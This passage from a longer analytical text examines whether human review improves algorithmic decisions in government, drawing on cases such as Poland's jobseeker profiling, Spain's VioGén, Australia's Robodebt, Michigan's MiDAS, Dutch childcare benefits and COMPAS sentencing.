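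In the example, the officers correct the tool's errors in 3% of cases but overturn correct outputs in 4.5%, so their review makes decisions less accurate overall. When a tool is wrong 10% of the time, review improves accuracy only if reviewers are more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one, and these officers are only six times as likely. They would need to catch more than 45% of the errors, up from 30%, or overturn fewer than about 3.3% of correct outputs, down from 5%.

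The same officers would be useful with a worse tool. If it were wrong in 300 cases, they would correct 90 of them but wrongly change 35 correct decisions, leaving 245 errors. If it were wrong in only 20, they would correct 6 and wrongly change 49, leaving 63. Their review reduces errors only when the tool is wrong in more than one case in seven. If an agency improves its software without changing the review, the review can start to add more errors than it removes.

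Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the 30 corrections all preserved rent support that the tool would have wrongly stopped, while the 45 new errors all let through payments that the agency should have suspended. The review would then be worth having if a wrongful suspension does more than one and a half times as much harm as a wrongful payment, which is probably true when a tenant might lose their home. Counting errors also requires a single right answer in each case, so it is of little use for a hardship award for which several amounts are lawful.

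### What a low override rate can mean

The officers in the example overturn 75 of 1,000 recommendations. Better officers might also overturn 75, but only recommendations that were wrong, cutting the errors from 100 to 25. An auditor who knew only the override rate could not tell the two groups apart.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. It would produce a low override rate, but so would an accurate tool or a rule that made changes difficult. To find out whether officers are following bad advice, an agency needs cases where someone has independently established the right answer. For example, experienced staff could assess a random sample of files without seeing the tool's output. The agency could then calculate separately how often officers overturned wrong and right recommendations. It could also measure how much the output influences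 officers by withholding it from some of them, as some trials with judges have done, but it would still need to know the right answers to judge whether that influence was good. Agencies seldom have such evidence, though a review of Michigan's unemployment fraud cases did compare cases with and without staff involvement.

A low rate can have many explanations, as Poland's job centres show. They used a profiling tool from 2014 to 2019. In *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska reconstruct how it worked from a leaked questionnaire and scoring rules that campaigners obtained through a court case. The tool had 24 questions, and each answer earned 0 to 8 points. Jobseekers who scored above 22 went into the middle group, which had access to the widest range of help. Those who scored above 59 went into a third group, whose members could in practice get very little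 help finding work. Eight of the answers came from registration records, and a counsellor entered the rest during an interview.

The counsellor could accept or refuse the result. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that counsellors overrode just under 1% of results, which is consistent with the figure of fewer than 4% in Putri and Syahrina's review.

AlgorithmWatch reports that most staff lacked the time to consider results in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. Staff could have accepted the results for these reasons without trusting the tool, and in a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres described profiling as useless in their daily work. A warning about automation bias, the tendency to believe a tool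 too readily, would not help staff who accept its results even though they think it is useless.

The override rate also leaves out what staff did before the result appeared. A jobseeker who had registered to get suitable job offers scored 0 on that question, while one who wanted health insurance scored 4. Someone with 57 points from the other questions would therefore stay at 57 and in the middle group with the first answer, but reach 61 and the third group with the second. A counsellor could change the outcome by steering the conversation, without pressing "refuse". Practice varied between offices. In many, the computer's result effectively settled the decision. In others, it was one part of a broader assessment, and staff sometimes adjusted decisions to suit the jobseeker. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same tool, finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology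 all shaped how well frontline staff could oversee it.

### Spanish police and the VioGén score

Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again. The risk level determines her protection, which ranges from occasional, discreet police checks at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest. Officers can raise the level if they see a greater danger. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

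Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit that began in 2021, gives the same figure and concludes that the police are leaving the decision on protection to an algorithm. In The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), officials also put acceptance at about 95%. These figures may not be independent. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) reports that Eticas had limited data on the system, and that critics distrust the more favourable published research because its authors work on the tool with the Spanish government.

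Even if the 95% figure is accurate, it does not show how many officers had considered changing the score, so Eticas's conclusion needs more support. Officers can also raise a score but not lower it, so they can protect a woman whose danger the formula underestimates but cannot free up protection that somebody else needs more.

The outcomes are alarming but hard to interpret. The Star reports that about 8% of women with a "negligible" score and 14% of those with a "low" score later reported further harm. Since 2007, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had negligible or low scores.

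A low risk is not zero, so a killing does not by itself prove that the score was wrong or that an officer should have raised it. Interpreting the 55 deaths also requires knowing how common low scores are. If 80% of all assessed women had low scores, then women with higher scores died at a greater rate, as expected if the scores work. Protection also affects the comparison, because a woman with a high score may have survived thanks to the alarm button. A better way to test the officers would be to give trained assessors a sample of files without the scores and check whether they spotted dangers that the officers had overlooked. Women could also help to correct their scores, but Eticas found that only 35% knew them.

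### Experiments on following advice

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties because researchers control what advice people see. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants made a decision about teachers' jobs using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

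The experiment tested only whether people defer to software more than to another person, so it would not reveal whether they defer too much to both. If an officer follows bad advice from software and a tenant loses a payment as a result, it matters little to the tenant that the officer would have followed a colleague just as readily.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated the first and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for this tendency to adopt advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

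An overall correction rate can hide selective adherence. Suppose the housing tool wrongly recommends suspending 50 tenants from a minority and 50 from the majority. If officers correct 10 of the errors in the first group and 30 in the second, they catch 40% overall, but the minority tenants are only a third as likely to have the error corrected. An agency would need to measure corrections separately for each group to notice the difference.

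In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after a major scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but civil servants may differ from the earlier participants in other ways, and researchers cannot repeat the experiment without the scandal's influence.

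Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and adding an explanation had no effect on their trust. The researchers conclude that officers could reject faulty recommendations if their own judgment is sound, but could also reject fair ones if it is biased.

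### A fair tool and a discriminatory one

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this second possibility on a larger scale. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play the part of applicants. The participants added up sets of numbers for five minutes to simulate work. To simulate repaying a loan, they received money that tripled in value and chose how much to return to the lender.

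The researchers used these results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy from about 91% to 84.5% by the researchers' measure. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers tested the models by cross-validation on the same small pool of applicants.

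In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals then each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The professionals earned more if the people they chose performed well. Those with the generic model knew that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

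Participants given discriminatory advice followed it as readily as others followed fair advice. Neither kind of advice influenced choices much. Even when a model rated one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model, and as a group they earned no more with advice than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use advice from software, rather than automation bias.

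The advice had only a weak influence, but it still changed who was chosen. Professionals deciding alone favoured women and Germans. With advice from the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender difference but not the preference for Germans. A high override rate is therefore no more reassuring than a low one, because reviewers can reject much of the advice, lose money by doing so, and still pass on some of its discrimination.

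The study gives less support to selective adherence than its conclusion suggests. Gaudeul and colleagues write that professionals followed the generic model more often when its advice matched their preferences. But someone who prefers men will often agree with a model that favours men, even without looking at its advice. The study's analysis found that personal preferences affected choices equally strongly whether people had a fair model, a generic model or no model. The advice and the preferences seem to have had separate, additive effects, with little sign that people used the advice to justify what they already wanted.

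These professionals were hiring strangers to do sums for a few euros, and none was exercising a public power. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of them said they represented their employer's perspective, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A benefits officer might feel similar pressure from a target for fraud savings.

### The case against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes the best-known argument that such findings undermine the law. Green examined 41 policies that require this oversight and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can provide it. The evidence suggested to him that they generally cannot, because they struggle to tell good advice from bad and their corrections often make decisions less accurate.

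Green's second objection is that requiring human oversight makes a flawed tool easier to adopt, because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes. When the tool does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the officer who approved the decision. Oversight that fails may therefore be worse than no oversight, since without it the agency would have had to defend the tool itself.

More recent evidence supports part of this. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, summarise a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and combining the two reduced performance where the AI outperformed people but improved it where it did not. This fits the override arithmetic, because reviewers of a more accurate tool have fewer errors to catch and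 more right answers to override by mistake. However, a combination that does worse than the AI alone can still do better than officials alone. The comparison with officials alone matters to an agency deciding whether to introduce advice, while the comparison with the better of the two matters to an agency deciding whether to keep its reviewers.

Green would replace human oversight with "institutional" oversight as the main protection. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision and show evidence that the proposed form of review works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The housing agency would have to produce something like the values of *c* and *f* for its own officers, since assigning an officer to approve suspensions would not alone satisfy the law.

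One answer to Green is that reviewers do more than correct errors. A tenant may need someone who will listen, accept a late document or use the hardship clause, and a study that scores decisions as right or wrong would not measure this. That is a good reason to keep officers in discretionary decisions, but it does not show that they protect against a faulty fraud model, as an agency is likely to claim. The other answer is that most reviewers have worked in bad conditions and would review better in better ones.

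### Making review work better

The evidence for that second answer is mixed. Lack of time clearly limited the Polish staff, but this does not show how much more time would have helped. They would also have needed protection from supervisors who might blame them for changing an outcome.

Training seems to help if people experience the software failing. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. This was a very small laboratory study, and a benefits agency's tool may make less obvious mistakes than the aid did. The Joint Research Centre's professionals asked for simpler help: guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had turned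 out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends both, along with continuous monitoring of outcomes, but the experiment did not test whether any of these would have changed the results.

Officers can also record their own judgment before they see the tool's output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other ways of prompting people to think. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did in their experiment with 199 participants. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a busy office might soon drop them. The Dutch police study suggests another risk. An officer who has already written "suspend" may accept a score that supports that decision and dismiss one that doesn't, which would preserve both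 good and bad first judgments.

Publishing a tool's accuracy could help officers judge how sceptical to be. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach found in 2019 that people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they saw in practice, and that the second could change the effect of the first. Benefits officers often see little of a tool's accuracy in practice, because they rarely learn whether a tenant whose benefits were suspended had done anything wrong. A single figure may also mislead them. A tool that is right 90% of the time overall might be right only 60% of the time for tenants with irregular earnings, where an officer's doubts are most useful.

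An agency will need a fairly large test to find out whether anything it tries has worked. If it audits 200 random files and the tool is wrong in 10% of them, it will have only about 20 wrong recommendations to study. If officers catch six of those, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, a range that includes the 45% they need to break even. Adding files with known errors to the officers' ordinary work would give a more precise estimate sooner, provided that the errors resemble those the tool makes and that no tenant's payment depends on the result.

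## Whether fixed rules do less harm than learned models: evidence from benefits administration

The number of mistakes a system makes matters greatly if reviewers miss many of them. Benefits agencies have used both fixed rules and learned models to look for overpayments and fraud, so their record can help test whether fixed rules do less harm. Many people think they do, and the EU AI Act partly reflects this view by excluding simple rule-based software from its definition of AI. Colorado's 900 incorrect rules already count against it. Australia and Michigan applied written rules to far more people, while the Dutch tax authorities and the city of Amsterdam used learned models.

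### How Robodebt averaged incomes

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a debt recovery scheme, later known as Robodebt, that looked for people who had under-reported their wages while on benefit. By law, a person's benefit for each fortnight depended on what they earned in that fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. The scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated each share as the person's income for that fortnight.

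Suppose someone earns 1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights without claiming benefit, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefit with no earnings. In this simplified scheme, claimants can earn 100 a fortnight before their benefit falls, and they lose half of anything above that. Averaging then produces a debt:

1. The year's earnings are 13 × 1,000 = 13,000.
2. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is 500 each.
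3. The apparent overpayment in each fortnight on benefit is 0.50 × (500 − 100) = 200.
4. Over 13 fortnights, the apparent debt is 2,600.

This person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Someone else who earned 500 in every fortnight of the year, claimed benefit for 13 of them and declared no income really would owe 2,600. Both earned 13,000 over the year, so any calculation based on the annual total gives the same result for both. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry, points out in Austaxpolicy that the method was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year differ.

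That inquiry, a Royal Commission, reported in July 2023. Its overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains what was new about the scheme. The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but a mismatch only prompted an officer to review the case. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, requiring the employer to give more detail. Under Robodebt, the employer's figure was enough to raise a debt unless the person disproved it, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, though the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. To save staff time, the department also left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters.

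The department planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. Some letters went to old addresses, and a person who never replied could receive a debt based on averaging. Others logged on and confirmed the annual total without any warning of how the system would use it. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme. It also added a 10% penalty to debts, which would increase the 2,600 in the example to 2,860. The government eventually repaid 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of 1.751 billion.

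The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Commission also concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. But the department had run a manual version in 2015, in which staff still relied on the employer's figure to raise a debt when a person did not respond. An officer who had to follow that rule would also have demanded the 2,600. If the officer could have asked the employer for dates, as officers had done before, they would have found the 13 fortnights without work and closed the case.

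### The officials who checked the rule

In late 2014, before Robodebt began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the proposal was being prepared, and the other had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The report cleared the other four people investigated of corrupt conduct.

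The Ombudsman examined the scheme's business rules in 2017 and concluded that they accurately reflected the law. Meanwhile, tribunal members set aside individual debts because averaging could not prove what a person had earned. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, and the department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The government changed its position only after two people went to the Federal Court in 2019. That September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence, and in November the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone.

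Readable rules helped lawyers find the fault before anyone received a letter. But the lawyers could not stop the scheme, and the officials who could have stopped it either did not know about the legal advice or did not act on it.

### Australia's unfinished framework

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Agencies would tell people in plain language when and how they automate decisions, give them a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the agencies' rules and algorithms. The Commission also proposed a body to audit these systems for fairness, usability and technical faults.

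The government has been slow to write the rules. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), a public consultation on a framework ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026, three years after the Royal Commission reported, the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing one. As described in GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced*, the commitment refers to "fair, accurate and transparent government decision-making" but specifies no systems, appeal routes or oversight body. A bill introduced by the independent MP Kate Chaney in September 2026 is more specific. According to OPAX, it would require risk assessments, a public register of systems and a way for staff to override high-risk automation, and would give the Ombudsman the power to audit.

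Agencies have automated more without waiting for a framework. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes an assessment tool that became mandatory in aged care in November 2025. Human assessors collect the information, but the tool classifies the person's funding level and the assessors cannot override it. By the time of the article, the health department had received 834 requests for internal review, and the Senate had passed a bill to make the tool support professional judgement instead of replacing it. A separate bill on disability support proposed to let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that Parliament passed that bill in August.

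In October the employment department also announced that it would resume some of the most severe automated penalties for jobseekers. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden IT system and failures to implement social security policy. The department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving training, while welfare advocates said it had not shown how it had dealt with unlawful decisions (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging influenced a 2018 ruling against it, thinks the reforms so far protect individuals better. But he argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that they do little about the structural reasons governments adopt such schemes.

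### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake and also accused people of fraud. It began using its system, MiDAS, in October 2013. The state had borrowed heavily from the federal government to pay benefits during the recession, and auditors had found that the agency might be failing to detect millions of dollars in overpayments.

MiDAS compared claims with the wages that employers reported and flagged discrepancies. Employers reported wages quarterly, so the agency spread them evenly over 13 weeks. A person who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 a week for the whole quarter and concealed earnings while claiming. If the person did not answer an online questionnaire within ten days, the system could find that they had committed fraud and impose a penalty without staff reviewing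 the case. Many people had stopped checking their online accounts after their claims ended. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had not given people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

The agency later reviewed its findings, which allows a rare comparison between cases that software decided alone and cases in which staff took part:

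| | Decided by the computer alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | More than 20,000, in 2016 | 14,454 of about 28,000, by May 2017 |
| Fraud findings that were wrong or reversed | 93% | 47.5% |

The first error rate comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and the second from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The gap suggests that staff prevented some errors, but it may exaggerate how many. The agency did not assign cases at random, so staff may have had cases with better evidence or with claimants who had replied. "Some level of staff involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to a single click.

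Even when staff were involved, the agency reversed nearly half of the findings. About 4,950 of the reversed findings (72%) had relied on averaged wages, so staff had often applied the same faulty method as the software. Another 22.5% of the reversals involved information that the agency received only after the original decision. A telephone call or a longer deadline might have prevented many of those errors. Some people whose findings the agency reversed may still have been overpaid, because it reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not.

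Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes people who lost their homes, had their wages garnished or went bankrupt. About 3,000 of them shared a $20 million settlement in 2024. The agency reviewed the cases of roughly 40,000 people and confirmed some of the fraud findings, so Carr's figure of about 40,000 people wrongly accused is probably too high.

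### The Dutch childcare benefit model

The Dutch tax authorities, who also pay childcare benefit, used a learned model to score applications by their risk of being inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as self-learning, meaning that it could change how it worked without a programmer writing the change. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but the system did not show them why a score was high.

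One of the model's factors was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. This gave non-Dutch applicants higher risk scores, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). The Dutch data protection authority concluded in *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory* that the tax authorities did not need this information to assess risk and had broken the law by using it. The regulator could not establish whether the tax authorities had also processed data on ethnicity, as Amnesty International acknowledges in *FAQ Xenofobe Machines* (2021).

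The Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the scandal brought down the government in January 2021. Officials opened some of the investigations because of their own suspicions about whole childminding agencies, so Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) goes too far in attributing the accusations to the model. Many of the debts were crushing because the authorities read the law strictly and could make a family repay its entire allowance over a small error. The highest administrative court accepted that reading until 2019. A fairer model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but the families it selected would have faced the same repayment demands.

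The discrimination did not depend entirely on machine learning either. People chose to give the model the citizenship field. They could instead have written a rule that added points for foreign nationality, though anyone who read it would have seen that it discriminated.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a learned model that would avoid these problems. From 2021 the city developed Smart Check to pick out applications for social assistance that needed further investigation. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register on Overheid.nl, the model used 15 data points and was trained on historical data, and an employee checked its results. The Digital Speaker's blog post *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* identifies it as an "explainable boosting machine", which learns a separate effect for each factor and adds them up, so a person can see how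 much each one contributed to a score.

The 15 data points left out sensitive characteristics such as nationality, but that does not guarantee equal treatment, because other information can act as a proxy, such as a postcode, which may be closely related to ethnicity. Even without data on nationality, a model could, for example, wrongly flag 30% of migrants who submit correct applications and 20% of Dutch nationals who do. Developers therefore need to compare results for different groups.

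The city's tests of Smart Check found bias against migrants and men. Its developers responded by reweighting the training data, which makes some past cases count for more than others so that the model learns less from the imbalance. When they then ran a pilot on real applications, the model was biased against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, which supported an investigation of the project. The Digital Speaker reports that it was also biased against Dutch nationals. The city abandoned Smart Check after concluding that it was neither fair nor effective enough.

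The reversal may have occurred because the developers had balanced the model on old cases, and new applicants differed from them. Chance may also have contributed, since a pilot has fewer people in each group. Either way, tests on historical data were not enough. The Pulitzer Center, which published the investigation, emphasises that Amsterdam had followed emerging best practice. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to make such a model fair, but the same practice also limited the harm, because flagged applicants faced extra scrutiny from an employee rather than an automatic debt, and the city stopped when the results were poor.

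### Which causes depend on the technique

The technique alone does not explain how much harm these systems did. Robodebt and MiDAS used written rules and harmed people on a large scale, while Smart Check used a learned model and ended as a pilot. Five causes contributed to the failures, and only one depends mainly on the technique:

| Cause | Does it depend on the technique? | Does it depend on deciding without a person? |
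|---|---|---|
| Wrong law | No. Averaging was a written rule, and the Dutch model used nationality unlawfully | No. Australian and Michigan staff also relied on averaging |
| Bad data | Partly. A learned model also builds errors in old records into its weights | Partly. Without staff, nobody may notice an obvious error |
| Reversed burden of proof | No | No, but automation makes it cheap to apply to many people |
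| Lack of review | No | Yes |
| Learned bias | Yes | No. Employees checked the results in both Dutch cases |

Bad data made Robodebt worse even where averaging might have worked. The system sometimes treated two versions of an employer's name as separate businesses and counted the earnings twice. In the example, this would raise the earnings from 13,000 to 26,000 and the apparent debt from 2,600 to 5,850. An officer might notice that someone appeared to have held two identical jobs.

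Robodebt's reversed burden of proof was a choice about how to treat people who did not reply, since software can close their cases as easily as it can raise debts against them. But in practice the choice was closely tied to automation, because the scheme's expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. If an officer had needed to investigate every case, the department could not have pursued hundreds of thousands of people over small discrepancies.

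Written rules can also treat groups unequally. Robodebt's income averaging did little harm to people with steady wages but a great deal to casual workers and students. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) connects the scheme's design to a political culture that viewed benefit recipients with suspicion. Learned models differ in that bias can enter without anyone choosing it, and can change when developers try to remove it. An agency can correct an averaging rule by requiring each fortnight's actual income, but Amsterdam's model had no equivalent rule to edit.

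### The missing successes

These cases cannot show which technique fails more often, because journalists and inquiries mainly investigate systems that go wrong. Suppose a country has 200 rule-based systems and 20 learned models. Four of each fail, and the press reports all eight. The techniques would look equally risky from the press reports, although the failure rates would be 2% for rule-based systems and 20% for learned models.

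This correction requires knowing how many systems agencies use. Australia's information commissioner looked at the websites of 23 federal agencies legally authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, iTnews reports. Those four were unclear about how they used automation.

Errors in fixed rules can also be easier to discover than bias in learned models. A person with payslips can prove that a debt calculated from averaged income is wrong, and a few hundred such people can attract attention. A person wrongly flagged by a learned model cannot tell from their own case that the model flags women or migrants more often. Lighthouse Reports needed records requests and months of negotiation before it could test Rotterdam's model for scoring welfare recipients. Bias in learned models may therefore be more common than the known cases suggest.

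The two techniques have also been used for different tasks. Robodebt and MiDAS calculated debts and issued demands for repayment, whereas the Dutch models selected people to investigate. A learned model that raised debts automatically might do as much harm as Robodebt, or more. To compare the techniques fairly, an agency would need to randomly sample decisions from systems that do the same task, including systems that have attracted no complaints. Reviewers would then need to establish the right answer in each case.

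## Whether a risk score remains advice in court

Researchers have been able to run controlled comparisons in criminal courts that are lacking in benefits administration, showing judges a risk score in some cases and withholding it in others. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, counted 28 American states that used such scores at sentencing. Other courts use them to set bail. Formally, the score is decision support, because a judge makes the order. These comparisons test whether it also works as decision support in practice.

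### From a criminal record to a number

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates whether an arrested person will miss a court hearing, be arrested again or be arrested for violence while awaiting trial. It uses nine factors, all from the person's age, current charge and criminal record. Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting who already has another charge pending, has one conviction for a minor offence and missed one hearing last year. The points in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give these results:

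| Factor | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One minor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missed one hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result shown to the judge | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No violence flag |

If the same person were 23, the new-arrest score would fall from 5 to 4. The developers took the points from a logistic regression on past cases and rounded them, according to Stanford Law School (2019). The PSA therefore resembles the credit scorecards described earlier, in which the numbers come from data but anyone can add them up. However, under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022), courts must automate the scoring to avoid mistakes and give the judge a report that shows every factor and keeps the three scores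 separate.

Before a score of 5 can lead to a recommendation, a court system has to write its own matrix that matches scores to conditions of release, as Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains. The matrix is a local policy about how much risk to accept, so two counties could give the same person different recommendations.

### Why Wisconsin treated COMPAS as support

COMPAS, the score in the leading American case, is much harder to inspect because its developer, Northpointe, treats the weights as a trade secret. The COMPAS report shows three bars that rate the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending from 1 to 10.

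Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of being the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. All three of his risk scores were high. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences that began with six years in confinement.

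Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because he could not check its secret formula, it was based on a group's behaviour, and it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the report's 21 answers about his record and offer other evidence against the scores. Judges could consider the score in an individual sentence if they weighed it with other factors. The court also found that including sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in choosing the sentence.

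The first answer is the weakest, because a defendant who confirms that the report lists the right number of arrests still cannot tell how much those arrests raised the score. The judge could not tell either. *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, points out that neither the court nor the defendant had seen the method used to calculate the score.

COMPAS counted as support because it was not the "determinative" factor. The trial judge had given other reasons and later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score. To keep it that way in future cases, the Supreme Court set limits:

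- **Permitted uses.** Judges may consider the score when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, and setting the conditions of that supervision.
- **Prohibited uses.** The score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether supervision in the community would be safe.
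- **Reasons.** The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.
- **Warnings.** The report must state that the weights are secret, that scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. It must also say that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its makers did not design it for sentencing.

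These limits are hard to reconcile. If a low score persuades a judge to keep one offender out of prison, and a similar offender with a higher score goes to prison, the score has helped determine who is imprisoned. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" the score but not "rely" on it. That distinction helps only if someone can tell whether a judge has considered a score or relied on it. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to record the tool's strengths and weaknesses. She also disclosed that the Supreme Court, after refusing to accept a brief from Northpointe, had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers.

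The judge whose sentence was under challenge supplied the evidence that the score made no difference. Even an honest judge may not know what sentence they would have chosen without seeing three high bars. And if COMPAS only ever confirms what judges have already decided, it does no harm, but it can't improve sentencing either.

### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that did not rely on judges' own accounts of how they decide. Court staff calculated the PSA for every arrested person but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge then chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which requires only a signed promise to return. The interim results cover 1,891 cases from the first year of the 30-month trial.

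The counts in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues' *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) show how the report affected decisions:

| | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
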